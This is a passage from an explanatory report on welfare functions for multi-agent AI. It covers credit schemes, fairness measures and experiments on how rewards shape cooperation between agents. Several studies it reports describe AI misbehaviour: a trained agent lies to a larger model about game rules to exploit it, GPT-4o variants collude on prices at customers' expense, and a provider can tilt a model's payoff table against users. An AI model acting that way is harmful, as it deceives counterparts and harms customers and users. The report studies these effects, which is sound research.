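Shapley shares can also reward the wrong action. Suppose an agent can choose a solo task that adds 4 whether or not its partner takes part, or a support task that adds 6 if the partner takes part and nothing otherwise. The team does better with the support task, but the agent's share is (4 + 4)/2 = 4 for the solo task and (0 + 6)/2 = 3 for the support task. This happens because the share averages in the case where the partner is absent, which never arises.

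Estimating a separate credit for each agent's action from past scores needs less computation, but it works badly when the score depends on how actions combine. *COSAC* (2026) demonstrates this with a game in which no sum of separate credits can represent the reward. Separate credits explained about 18 per cent of the variation in new rewards, while adding terms for pairs of actions raised this to 64 per cent. The concert game has the same problem. With the sum as the welfare function, the score is 5 if both assistants choose one concert, 4 if both choose the other, and 0 if they choose different concerts. Any set of separate credits for the tickets gives a total that is wrong by at least 2.25 for at least one combination of choices.

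All these schemes measure how much an agent contributes to the score, not how much its principal benefits. Both assistants get the same credit at Bach, although Ruth gets 4 and Karim gets 1.

### Own reward plus a weight on others' welfare

A developer can instead start from the agent's existing reward and add something for other people. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, do this with "caring coefficients", which set how much each party's reward counts. If Ruth's own payoff has a weight of 1, her assistant's reward is

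r = Ruth's payoff + α × Karim's payoff.

In the booking game from the first section, this reward can remove the incentive to book every table in town. If Karim's assistant books one table, Ruth's assistant gets 3 + 3α for booking one and 4 + α for booking everywhere. If Karim's books everywhere, Ruth's gets 1 + 4α for booking one and 2 + 2α for booking everywhere. In both cases, booking one table is better when α is above one half. If that holds for both assistants, the only equilibrium is for each to book one table, which gives each diner 3. Garrido-Merchán says that researchers who add other agents' rewards in this way should report that they have changed the game, since the agents haven't found a better solution to the original one.

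The weighted reward gives an agent credit for good luck it did not cause, which adds noise. It also does not depend on how badly off the other person is, so an extra unit for Karim is worth α whether he has 1 unit or 100.

Alamdari and colleagues propose two alternatives to the weighted sum. One replaces it with the prospects of whoever is worst off. The other penalises the agent for making other people's prospects worse than they were at the start, but gives no credit for improving them. Under this version, an agent that walked off with a shared hammer would lose reward, but one that left spare nails for the next worker would gain none. These versions add the term for other people only when the agent finishes its task, so an agent that has done damage may be able to avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy for their basic weighted version always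 finishes if every step gives the agent a negative reward and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

### What one more unit is worth to each party

Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how a welfare function can supply the weights itself. They consider systems such as networks of traffic lights that serve many users, and use the chain rule from calculus:

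direction that raises W = Σ (marginal value of user k's payoff) × (direction that raises user k's payoff).

The marginal value of a user's payoff is how much the welfare function W rises for each small increase in that payoff. Training on W therefore works like training on a weighted sum of users' payoffs, where the weights are these marginal values and change as the payoffs change.

Suppose Ruth has x = 4 and Karim has y = 1, as they do at Bach. The marginal values are as follows:

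| Welfare function | One more unit for Ruth | One more unit for Karim |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, x + y | 1 | 1 |
| Product, xy | 1 | 4 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 |
| Inequality-averse, x + y − b(x − y) | 1 − b | 1 + b |

Under the product, an extra unit for Ruth adds (x + 1)y − xy = y, which is 1, and an extra unit for Karim adds x, which is 4. The minimum is Karim's payoff, so changing Ruth's payoff alone cannot raise it. The inequality-averse weights are the ones that led to levelling down when b was above 1. If b is 0.5, Karim's units count three times as much as Ruth's.

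The weights are different at Stravinsky, where both people have 2. Under the product, an extra unit for either person is worth 2. Under the minimum, an agent that can help only one person at a time gets no reward signal for helping, because the other person still has 2.

### Three moves from the same starting point

Suppose the assistants have settled on Bach, and Ruth's assistant has three options. It can offer to toss a fair coin between the concerts, for expected payoffs of (3, 1.5). It can give Karim Ruth's excellent seat, which he would barely notice but she would miss badly, for payoffs of (2, 1.5). Or it can take a slightly better seat that was meant for Karim, for payoffs of (5, 0.5). The seat payoffs are invented.

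| | Sum | Product | Minimum | Inequality-averse, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at (4, 1) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Offer the coin, (3, 1.5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Give up the seat, (2, 1.5) | 3.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| Take Karim's seat, (5, 0.5) | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.25 |

Only the sum rewards taking Karim's seat. It trains the assistant to take whenever Ruth gains more than Karim loses, even though Karim already has less, and to give whenever Karim gains more than Ruth loses.

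The product rewards only the coin. It trains Ruth's assistant to compromise proportionally, giving something up if Karim's payoff grows by a larger factor than Ruth's shrinks. With the coin, Karim's payoff is multiplied by 1.5 and Ruth's by 0.75, so the product rises by an eighth. Giving up her seat halves Ruth's payoff, which is too large a loss for the same gain to Karim.

Only the minimum rewards giving up the seat, and it rewards the coin just as much because Karim ends up with 1.5 either way. It trains the assistant to make any sacrifice that helps the worse-off person, as long as Ruth doesn't become the worse-off person. It also gives the assistant no reason to get Ruth a free upgrade, so it is hard to see why she would use this assistant.

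An assistant trained on the inequality-averse function makes concessions up to a fixed ratio of Ruth's loss to Karim's gain. With b at 0.5, it will give up as many as three of Ruth's units for each unit Karim gains. It will therefore accept the coin, where she loses two units for each one he gains, but it won't give up the seat, where she loses four.

Marginal values can be a poor guide to moves this large. Giving up the seat lowers the score from 4 to 3, although it would leave the score unchanged if Karim's units stayed four times as valuable as Ruth's, as they are at (4, 1). The score falls because Ruth's remaining units become more valuable as she gives some up, and Karim's become less valuable as he gains.

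### Averaging before or after applying the function

The coin scored 4.5 under the product because the calculation averaged the payoffs first, to (3, 1.5), and then multiplied them. If the developer instead multiplies the payoffs within each episode and then averages the results, the coin scores only 4, because each concert scores 4. An assistant trained this way has no reason to offer the coin. The sum is 4.5 in either order.

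Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, prefer to score the welfare of each episode before averaging. They compare a policy that gives one of two users 1 and the other 0, at random, with a policy that always gives both slightly less than 0.5. Averaging payoffs first favours the random policy, even though one user gets nothing in every episode. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, compare a random mixture of two lopsided actions with a steady action. The product of the mixture's payoffs is 25 if they are averaged first but only 9 in each episode, while the steady action's product is 16 either way.

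The better order depends on whether the same people meet again. If Ruth and Karim go to a concert every week, the coin will give them an average of about 3 and 1.5 a week, so averaging first describes their lives quite well. If they go only once, one of them will lose the toss. Even then, Diamond's argument about the kidney supports averaging first, because that order gives credit for offering both people a chance.

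Functions other than the sum are harder to train on, whichever order the developer uses. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, so it can judge an action by its immediate reward and what is likely to follow. Under the sum, giving someone a unit always earns a reward of 1. If the developer averages first and uses the product, the value of an action depends on how much each person gets on average under the agent's whole policy, including in situations the agent isn't currently in. Kim and colleagues add that the best policy may have to be random.

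If the developer calculates welfare for each episode and then averages, the agent has to remember what has already happened. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys a household's groceries and should know whose favourite dessert it bought last week. In a more formal example, one of n users, chosen at random, gets one unit, and the agent must then give one unit to every user but one. An agent that remembers who got the first unit can leave that user out, so everyone ends with 1 and Nash welfare (which Fan and colleagues calculate as the geometric mean) is 1. An agent without memory leaves out the right user with probability 1/n. Otherwise somebody ends with 0 and Nash welfare is 0, so the agent's expected Nash welfare is 1/n.

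Kim and colleagues give the agent a record of each person's total so far and set the reward at each step to the change in welfare:

reward at step t = W(totals after the step) − W(totals before it).

These rewards add up to W at the end of the episode. If Ruth's total is 4, Karim's is 1 and W is the product, giving Karim a unit earns 8 − 4 = 4 and giving Ruth one earns 5 − 4 = 1. At the start, when both totals are 0, the first unit earns nothing, whoever gets it, because the product is still 0. Fan and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by adding a small constant to each total and maximising the sum of the logarithms.

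A suitable reward doesn't make the best policy easy to find. Fan and colleagues prove that optimising expected Nash welfare is intractable even when nothing happens by chance and the problem is small enough to list every state in a table. Suppose an agent hands out 20 items, one at a time, to 4 people. The table has only 80 entries, but there are about 1.1 trillion ways to divide the items. To maximise the sum of people's welfare, the agent can give each item to whoever values it most, but to maximise the product, it has to consider who gets the other items too. Computer scientists already knew that dividing items to maximise the product is APX-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best answer unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Finding the best policy must be at least as hard. A computer could still solve some small cases,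 since the result concerns how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem.

Averaging first avoids this obstacle, because a lottery can in effect split an item, and Fan and colleagues note that an efficient method exists for that version. For their own version, they propose Welfare Q-Learning. For each action in each state, this algorithm stores a separate estimate of each person's future reward. It adds these estimates to what each person has already received and picks the action with the highest resulting welfare. The estimates provably converge, but the resulting policy may not be the best one. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025), by three of the same researchers, gives an algorithm that tracks time and accumulated reward. It provably comes close to the best policy for smooth functions, and its running time is manageable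 when the number of parties is small and fixed.

### How much of the past to count

Developers also have to choose the period over which they add up payoffs before applying the function. Suppose Ruth and Karim go to one concert a week for two weeks. If developers multiply the two people's payoffs for each week separately, every week scores 4 whichever concert the pair attends. If developers multiply the two-week totals, Bach twice gives (8, 2) and scores 16, and Stravinsky twice gives (4, 4) and also scores 16. One of each gives (6, 3) and scores 18, so the longer period favors taking turns.

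Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, compare three choices. An agent that looks only at the current step can favour the same person every time without noticing. An agent that counts the whole past can overcorrect. If Alice has used a service alone for ten weeks before Bob joins, the agent may give Bob everything until he catches up, although Alice took nothing from him. Kumar and Yeoh propose fading the past gradually:

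running total = γ × previous running total + current payoff,

where γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a past payoff loses half its weight in about 7 steps, and with γ at 0.99 it takes about 69.

Kumar and Yeoh also found a practical reason to let the record of the past fade. They trained an agent to share out two resources at each step among ten recipients, two of whom consistently had higher needs scores and so got more benefit from each resource. With a full record, the agent learned to be fair over 500 steps, but over 10,000 steps it was no fairer than an agent with no memory. They attribute this to the running totals, which grow without limit under a full record. Agents with fading memories kept learning. Nash welfare worked well with γ at 0.9, while the minimum needed 0.99 because its reward changes only when something affects the worst-off recipient.

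The experiment shows that one standard training algorithm struggles with ever-growing inputs, not that full memory is unworkable. The choice of γ also matters morally, because a half-life of seven weeks leaves someone whom the system neglected for most of last year with almost no claim to compensation this year. Kumar and Yeoh point out that people tend to forgive old wrongs, but those who were wronged may not agree that a machine should forgive on their behalf.

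### One developer or several

A developer that trains all the agents can choose every reward. Zimmer and colleagues assume a single designer of this kind. The designer can give all the agents the group's score, switch to difference rewards if learning is too slow, and have the agents exchange information during training. Because the agents have no owners who might object, the designer can choose whichever credit scheme produces the best behaviour.

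A developer that controls only its own agent can't change the other agents' rewards. Suppose Ruth's developer gives her assistant a weight of 0.6 on Karim's payoff in the booking game, while Karim's developer gives his assistant no weight on hers. Ruth's assistant books one table and Karim's books everywhere, so Ruth gets 1 and Karim gets 4. The total rises from 4 to 5, which is an improvement if welfare is the sum of payoffs. But Ruth's payoff falls from 2 to 1, and she would do better with a selfish assistant. This problem doesn't arise in Alamdari and colleagues' model because only one agent learns and the others keep fixed policies.

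Ruth's developer could instead train her assistant to take account of how Karim's assistant learns. Garrido-Merchán describes this approach, called opponent shaping, as adding a second term to the usual learning signal:

total effect on Ruth = direct effect of her assistant's change + effect of how Karim's assistant adapts to it.

With the second term, Ruth's assistant can benefit from rewarding Karim's for cooperating, for example by booking a single table only as long as his does the same. In repeated games like this one, agents trained with opponent shaping have learned to cooperate where ordinary learners ended up defecting. Opponent shaping requires repeated interactions and a partner that adapts. Because Ruth's assistant influences Karim's for her benefit, it may learn to push for whichever cooperative outcome suits her best.

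Separate owners could also agree to let a platform charge their agents for the harm they do to others. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each party pays the best total the others could have had without it, minus the total they actually get. If the concert payoffs are amounts of money and the platform picks the concert with the highest total, it picks Bach, and Ruth pays 1 because Karim gets 1 instead of the 2 he would have had at Stravinsky. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is the difference reward in another form. The mechanism makes honesty each party's best policy, but it maximizes the sum of payoffs, and someone must have the authority to collect the payments.

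Separate owners can also leave, which makes some ways of sharing credit unstable. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, any two of three agents can secure a prize worth 1, and no agent can secure anything alone. The Shapley value gives each agent a third. Two owners could do better by dropping the third and taking half each, but the excluded owner could then offer one of them more than half to switch sides. Under any division, some pair would do better on its own.

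## Which dispositions are rewarded in training experiments

Marginal values show which concessions a welfare function rewards, but an agent still has to learn to make them. It may settle into a habit that earns a moderate reward and never discover a better habit, or learn to cooperate only because all its training partners do. Experiments can show which dispositions training on a given reward produces.

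### Properties that matter when agents meet

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Elena Tilli, lists 27 properties that may help to predict how dealings between agents turn out. The list grew out of a workshop in 2025 and covers agents' motives, their understanding of others, their communication, their handling of social norms and their strategic skill. Five of the properties bear most directly on welfare functions:

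- Altruism is a tendency to benefit others at a material cost to oneself. Ruth's assistant would show it by giving Karim her good seat.
- Positional preferences concern how an agent does compared with others. They include spite, which means directly disvaluing other people's gains, and the wish to end up ahead.
- Impartiality means cooperating equally well with different partners when the differences between them are irrelevant. An assistant that shared bookings only with assistants of its own brand would lack it.
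- Third-party sanctioning means punishing someone for breaking a norm, even when the victim was somebody else.
- Exploitability is how easily others can take advantage of the agent.

Tilli makes no claim about which properties are desirable, because that depends on an agent's other properties and on where people deploy it. For instance, altruism is fairly safe in an agent that notices when its partner is cheating, but can lead to large losses if the agent doesn't notice. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, similarly describes punitiveness as promoting cooperation in some contexts and conflict in others. It also distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism. An agent that always cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma (a game with the structure of the booking game) is altruistic, but few people would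 deploy it, since any selfish agent could exploit it.

Tilli doubts that such games reveal much about advanced agents. The games are simple, and they are so famous that language models' training data probably includes descriptions of them. Small changes of wording can also change a model's choices. A model may detect that it is being tested, or cooperate only because it lacks the strategic ability to work out what it could gain by defecting. Tilli would prefer researchers to test one property at a time and then use simulations to check the predictions. Most of the experiments below are simulations of the kind she criticises, so they are better evidence about how rewards change behaviour than about what deployed agents will do.

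### Cleaning a river and sharing an orchard

Two video games, Cleanup and Harvest, have become standard tests of cooperation. In Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if an agent keeps a nearby river clean. Cleaning earns no points and takes the agent away from the orchard. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and a patch that agents strip bare never recovers. In both games, agents can also fire a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target.

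Hughes and co-authors brought inequity aversion into these games in 2018, adapting Fehr and Schmidt's model of human fairness. Their agents lost reward when others earned either more or less than they did. The researchers concluded that inequity aversion improves cooperation.

Agents could also learn spite from the penalty for being behind. Suppose an agent has 60 points, another has 120, and the penalty is half the gap. The first agent's reward is 60 − 30 = 30. If it fires the beam at the other, it has 59 points and the other has 70, so its reward rises to 59 − 5.5 = 53.5. The reward rises by the same amount whether the other agent was a free-rider or just picked apples faster, so the formula doesn't distinguish punishment from spite.

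Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, didn't find this in Cleanup. Their agents all fired the beam often at first, while acting at random, but quickly learned to stop.

Wei and colleagues combined altruism with fairness by using a power mean as each agent's reward. In Cleanup, they gave the agent's own payoff a weight of 0.3 and its partner's a weight of 0.7, with an exponent of 0.2 (the lower the exponent, the more the worse-off party counts). These settings make an agent very generous. It slightly prefers getting 1 while its partner gets 9, which it scores at about 5.1, to each getting 5, which it scores at 5.

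The researchers compared pairs of these agents with pairs trained on three other rewards, in a version of Cleanup where half of all cleaning attempts fail. They ran training ten times for each reward. The evenness score is 1 if both agents clean equally often and 0 if one does all the cleaning.

| Reward | Total points per step | Evenness of cleaning | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
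| Own points | 0.12 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Average of both agents' points | 0.18 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Own points minus penalties for inequality | 0.14 | 0.22 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |

The second row is surprising. The average reward is exactly what the first column measures, apart from a factor of two, yet pairs trained on it scored 42 per cent less than pairs with the combined reward. They cleaned almost as often in total but got only 0.64 points for each use of the cleaning beam, compared with 1.03. They would have received more reward if they had shared the cleaning, so the failure must lie in learning and not in the objective. One agent learned to clean, the other learned to pick apples, and they stayed in those roles.

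The combined reward had some advantages in the comparison, so we can't attribute the gap between the last two rows to altruism alone. Wei and colleagues chose its weights and exponent by searching for settings that worked well in the game. The agents with the combined reward also considered expected totals, while the inequity-averse agents considered recent points.

Their follow-up tests in Cleanup are easier to interpret because they changed one parameter at a time. Making agents more altruistic, by lowering the weight on their own points from 0.9 to 0.1, made pairs clean more, but at the lowest weights equality and the sharing of work fell sharply. Making agents more concerned with equality, by lowering the exponent from 1 to −0.2, hardly changed the amount of cleaning but spread both the work and the apples more evenly.

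Fairness mattered less in Harvest. In a single training run for each reward, agents trained on their own points had the most equal results, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect equality, but they stripped the orchard and earned only 0.49 points per step. Agents trained on the combined reward earned 0.72 points per step and scored 0.96 for equality. Judging by equality alone would therefore have favored the agents that stripped the orchard.

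In all these pairs, both agents had the same preferences. An agent that would rather have 1 and 9 than 5 and 5 is safe with a partner that shares that preference, but the experiment doesn't show how it would fare with a selfish one. Wei and colleagues also found that their agents tended not to punish free-riders, which they count as a limitation because punishment helps sustain cooperation among people.

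### Language models with greedy partners

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested what happens when cooperative agents meet selfish ones in three two-player games. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the name removed and the choices relabelled A and B, which reduces the chance that a model repeats a memorized answer. In another, players divided hats, books and balls without talking.

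In the third game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each privately receives a rock, paper or scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages, then both state how many coins they want. If their claims total more than ten, they split the coins in proportion to their claims. The best joint strategy is to be honest and let the player with the winning hand take everything, which gives each player an average of 50 per round. If both always claim all ten, each gets five coins, worth either 50 or 5, for an average of 27.5.

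When each agent learned from its own payoff, every model family tested became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models were fairly cooperative at first but stopped cooperating as training went on. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins. These results support Tilli's warning that the cooperative behavior of current models, which comes mostly from training to be helpful and harmless, may be weak evidence of how agents trained for other purposes will behave.

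The researchers then changed only the reward, from each agent's own payoff to the sum of both payoffs. The resulting agents averaged 49.9 with each other, almost the maximum. When paired with agents trained on individual payoffs, they got 17.5 and their partners got 50.6.

To produce agents that cooperate without being exploited, Piche and colleagues adapted a form of opponent shaping called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent's usual result in that situation. Ordinary training strengthens actions in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a term. Leaving out the factors that discount older and later rounds, the signal is

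own advantage + β × partner's advantage × sum of own past advantages,

where β (beta) sets how much the added term counts. Suppose β is 1 and an action costs the agent 1 but gains its partner 3. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the signal is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, so training strengthens the generous action. If they add up to −2, the signal is −1 − 6 = −7, so training weakens it. An agent therefore learns to be generous after things have gone well for it and to withhold cooperation, or retaliate, after they have gone badly.

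The table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split and three welfare functions calculated from those averages. "Cooperative" agents learned from the sum of payoffs, and "greedy" agents from their own payoffs. "Reciprocal" agents learned by Advantage Alignment.

| Pairing | Payoffs | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperative agents | 49.9, 49.9 | 99.8 | 2,490 | 49.9 |
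| Two reciprocal agents | 41.6, 41.6 | 83.2 | 1,731 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocal and cooperative | 44.9, 37.1 | 82.0 | 1,666 | 37.1 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5, 50.6 | 68.1 | 886 | 17.5 |
| Reciprocal and greedy | 26.2, 30.0 | 56.2 | 786 | 26.2 |
| Two greedy agents | 27.5, 27.5 | 55.0 | 756 | 27.5 |

With a greedy partner, the cooperative agent produces more total welfare than the reciprocal one, because the greedy agent gains more than the cooperative agent loses. Someone who judged agents by total welfare against greedy partners would therefore recommend the agent that gets exploited. Nash welfare, the product of the agents' payoffs, also favours the cooperative agent, and only the minimum payoff favours the reciprocal one. Nash welfare no longer favours the cooperative agent if we take mutual greedy play as the disagreement point, because the cooperative agent gets 17.5, less than the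 27.5 it would get by being greedy too.

These scores treat the greedy agent's behaviour as fixed, but the best argument for reciprocity is that a partner may learn from it. When the researchers froze a reciprocal agent and trained a new agent against it for selfish reward, the new agent learned to cooperate. When the frozen partner was instead GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that was set to reason only briefly, the new agent learned to exploit it. In some rounds, the new agent told the larger model that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and claimed fewer coins.

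The reciprocal agents weren't wholly fair. When playing with unconditional cooperators, they took more than half of the joint payoff. In the game with hats, books and balls, they got 134 and the cooperators got 103. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to train a different model, Olmo 3, ended in malformed text. The method also uses both agents' advantage estimates during training, which competing companies may not want to share.

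Agents became greedy again in every run when β was set to zero, so their reciprocity depended on the added term. That term changes how agents learn from their own payoffs, and the reward contains no welfare function.

### Helping everyone or helping selectively

In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of reciprocity, between AI agents and simulated people who copy one another. They used the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers a share of a pot and a receiver accepts or refuses. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. In their main settings, proposers offer either 50 or 10 per cent, and receivers either refuse anything below 50 per cent (strict) or accept both offers (lenient).

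The model has 100 simulated human proposers, 100 simulated human receivers and a varying number of AI agents whose behaviour is fixed. The humans tend to imitate whoever in their role earns more. When this tendency is strong, AI proposers that always offer half fail to spread fairness, however many there are. Lenient receivers get as much from these AI proposers as strict ones do, and can also accept small offers from other proposers, so no receiver has a reason to become strict. Human proposers then keep making small offers, because an accepted small offer leaves them with 90 per cent instead of 50.

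Strict AI receivers work better, because proposers earn less from small offers to them, but it takes about 58 of them. With selective AI proposers, about eight are enough. They offer half to strict receivers and a tenth to lenient ones. Strict receivers therefore earn more from them, other receivers copy the strict ones, and human proposers have to offer more. Unconditionally generous proposers can still help in this model, since a mixture of 38 of them and 20 strict receivers did as well as 58 strict receivers.

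The advantage of selective agents may depend on the settings. Across many combinations of offers, numbers of agents and strengths of imitation, populations with selective proposers became almost completely fair in about half of cases. In a similar test with unconditional agents, populations did so in about 88 per cent of cases, but many of them also contained strict AI receivers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Song and colleagues also assume that selective agents know in advance exactly what each receiver will accept.

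Selective generosity can be unpleasant for the people subject to it. A landlord's agent using this strategy would offer good terms to tenants who could walk away and bad terms to those desperate enough to accept anything. Tenants might eventually learn to hold out for more, but someone who needs a flat by Friday can't risk doing so.

A utilitarian has no reason to use any of these agents. Every accepted offer divides the same pot, so the shares sum to 1 whether everyone makes and accepts small offers or everyone makes and accepts fair ones. A refusal reduces the sum to zero, so strict agents lower total welfare until proposers adapt. Moving from a split of 10 and 90 per cent to an equal one does raise the product of the shares, from 0.09 to 0.25, and the minimum, from 0.1 to 0.5. But someone who measures welfare by the product or the minimum would still have to subtract the cost of building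 and running the agents, which the model leaves out. Song and colleagues acknowledge that such costs could lower overall welfare even where fairness spreads.

### Cooperation at somebody else's expense

Two agents can also cooperate in a way that harms people outside the game. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o to imitate worked answers to simple economic games, without using rewards. They calculated the right answers for one version from self-interest alone, and for the other from a mix of self-interest and a Kant-inspired rule based on what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

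The researchers then had the models set prices in a market with two sellers. When the instructions hinted at collusion, all the models charged more than the competitive equilibrium price. The original GPT-4o charged the most, close to the monopoly price, followed by the self-interested version and then the Kantian one. When the instructions stressed competition, the self-interested version charged the equilibrium price and the Kantian one charged well below it.

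The original model was also the one Lu and colleagues describe as excessively cooperative in simple games. Cooperation between sellers makes customers pay more, so collusion would count as a success if the score included only the two sellers' profits. The Kantian rule has a similar problem. If only the sellers count, following the rule seems to lead to collusion, because each would be better off if both charged the monopoly price. The Kantian model's low prices suggest that it learned something broader than the formula applied to two sellers, but the experiment doesn't show what.

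A separate test comes close to measuring impartiality. The researchers asked the models about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives. Both trained versions approved of such cars. The self-interested version was less willing to buy one when family members would be riding in it, while the Kantian version gave the same answer whoever the passengers were. Many people would think less of a parent who made no exception for family, which illustrates why Tilli declines to call any of her properties desirable in general.

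### What happens when the model's welfare counts

GTAlign raises the opposite question about standing, because its reward, √(user's welfare × model's welfare), includes the welfare of the model, which may not have any. Zhu and colleagues trained the same base model with this reward and with three alternatives: the user's welfare alone, the model's welfare alone, and an equally weighted sum of the two. The table shows the user's welfare on four sets of questions after each kind of training.

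| Reward used in training | Mathematics | Writing | Ambiguous questions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's welfare | 0.378 | 0.472 | 0.735 | 0.751 |
| Model's welfare | 0.303 | 0.261 | 0.561 | 0.531 |
| Equally weighted sum | 0.292 | 0.397 | 0.618 | 0.620 |
| Square root of the product | 0.417 | 0.465 | 0.656 | 0.622 |

Training on the user's welfare alone gave users higher scores on three of the four sets than training on the user's and the model's welfare together. Adding the model's welfare lowered users' scores by about 11 per cent on ambiguous questions, 17 per cent on safety and a tiny amount on writing, but raised them by 10 per cent on mathematics.

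GTAlign's losses in user welfare probably come from answer length and reasoning speed. Together these make up half of the user's welfare score. The other half is answer quality, on which GTAlign scored higher than the user-only model on all four sets. The model's welfare score combines answer quality and length with a score for game-theoretic reasoning, which requires a payoff table in a set format. The user-only model rarely used that format, which lowered both its own welfare score and its social welfare score. Including the model's welfare in this experiment therefore mostly meant rewarding a particular style of reasoning and counting answer quality a second time.

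That might still be a useful training technique. A required format can make a model reason more carefully, which may be why the user did better on mathematics under the joint reward than under a reward for the user's welfare alone. But the human ratings don't show whether users prefer the joint reward, because the three raters compared GTAlign only with the base model and a model trained on example answers, not with the model trained on the user's welfare alone.

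The model's share of the score could also come to represent the provider's interests. Zhu and colleagues show how a provider can edit the payoff table while the model is answering, to suit its pricing. Long answers cost the provider money under a flat subscription but earn it money when users pay per token (a short piece of text). The researchers admit that a provider could use this against users, but reply that auditors can see the bias in the table and that the score falls to zero if the user's welfare does. This second safeguard offers little protection against moderate losses. If the user has 0.6 and the model has 0.8, the score is about 0.69. If the user falls to 0.5 and the model rises to 1, the score rises to about 0.71.

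### Caring about welfare and producing it

An agent can naturally be described as caring about collective welfare if its reward includes other people's payoffs. It produces welfare if its behavior makes people better off. The experiments include agents that care about welfare without producing it, and agents that do the reverse.

The pairs in Cleanup that learned from average points were trained to raise the total, but their total was low. Similarly, in GTAlign, the model trained on the sum of the user's and the model's welfare scored lower on that sum than the model trained on the square root of their product, on all four sets of questions. On mathematics, the sums were 0.92 and 1.03 respectively. An ideal learner trained on the sum would score at least as high on it as one trained on the product, so this result reflects the training methods and gives no moral reason to prefer the product.

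Reciprocal agents learn from their own payoffs, yet two of them produce about 50 per cent more in Trust-and-Split than two greedy agents. This suits their principals, but the cooperation is less dependable because it lasts only while it benefits the agents. Unconditional cooperators already got less than their share, and people who can't retaliate, such as the customers of two colluding sellers, would have no protection at all. A reward that includes these people's welfare protects them more directly, provided that other agents can't exploit the agents trained with it.

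Some of these experiments isolate the effect of the welfare function better than others. Zhu and colleagues change only the reward across four models. Piche and colleagues also change only the reward when they switch from each agent's own payoff to the sum of payoffs, as do Wei and colleagues when they switch from an agent's own points to the average or vary one number in their formula. Lu and colleagues hold the training method fixed but compare two kinds of individual preference. Advantage Alignment changes the learning rule, and the agents in the Ultimatum Game don't learn. None of these experiments trains agents for separate principals on the sum, the product and the minimum in turn, and none measures spite after training. Many entries in the table are therefore inferences from the formulas.

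| Disposition | Welfare function that rewards it | Context in which it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | Sum (measured in Trust-and-Split) | A greedy partner takes most of the gains (measured) |
| Sharing unpaid work evenly | Power mean with a large weight on the partner (measured in Cleanup) | One agent is much better at the work than the other (inferred) |
| Balancing two parties' interests | Square root of the product (measured in GTAlign) | One of the parties is the model or its provider, and the user loses (measured on three of four sets of questions) |
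| Cooperating but retaliating against greed | Minimum, when the partner is greedy (inferred from measured payoffs; the agents learned from their own) | The partner cooperates unconditionally and gets less than its share (measured) |
| Refusing unfair offers | Product or minimum, if proposers adapt (inferred) | The proposer never adapts, so both get nothing (inferred) |
| Generosity only to those who hold out | Product or minimum, if fairness spreads (inferred) | People in need accept bad terms (inferred) |
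| Spite towards those who are ahead | Inequality-averse welfare with a penalty rate above 1 (inferred) | The better-off person loses and nobody gains (inferred) |

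## How the choice of score changes the verdict on existing language models

Researchers also use welfare functions to judge models that have already been released. The rankings depend on the welfare function as well as on the models, and *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* reports enough results to show how much.

### A mayor and twelve workers

In this benchmark, each of 20 language models plays the mayor of a small town who hands out tasks to 12 workers. The workers are smaller language models, and the tasks are mathematics problems and questions that require several facts. A worker earns a commission for every task it receives, even if it gets the answer wrong, so the benchmark measures a worker's welfare by the number of tasks it receives. If a worker fails, the mayor can give the task to another. The benchmark has 63 sequences of 50 tasks, grouped so that the same workers tend to do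 well throughout a sequence. A mayor that assigns tasks only to get the best results will therefore keep choosing the same few workers.

The benchmark measures efficiency by return, which is the reward for correct answers divided by the time taken to produce them. That time is the length of an answer divided by the speed at which the worker produces text, so a capable but slow worker can have a low return.

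It measures equality as one minus the Gini coefficient, which compares every worker with every other:

Gini = (sum of the gaps between workers' task counts, over all ordered pairs) / (2 × n² × average task count),

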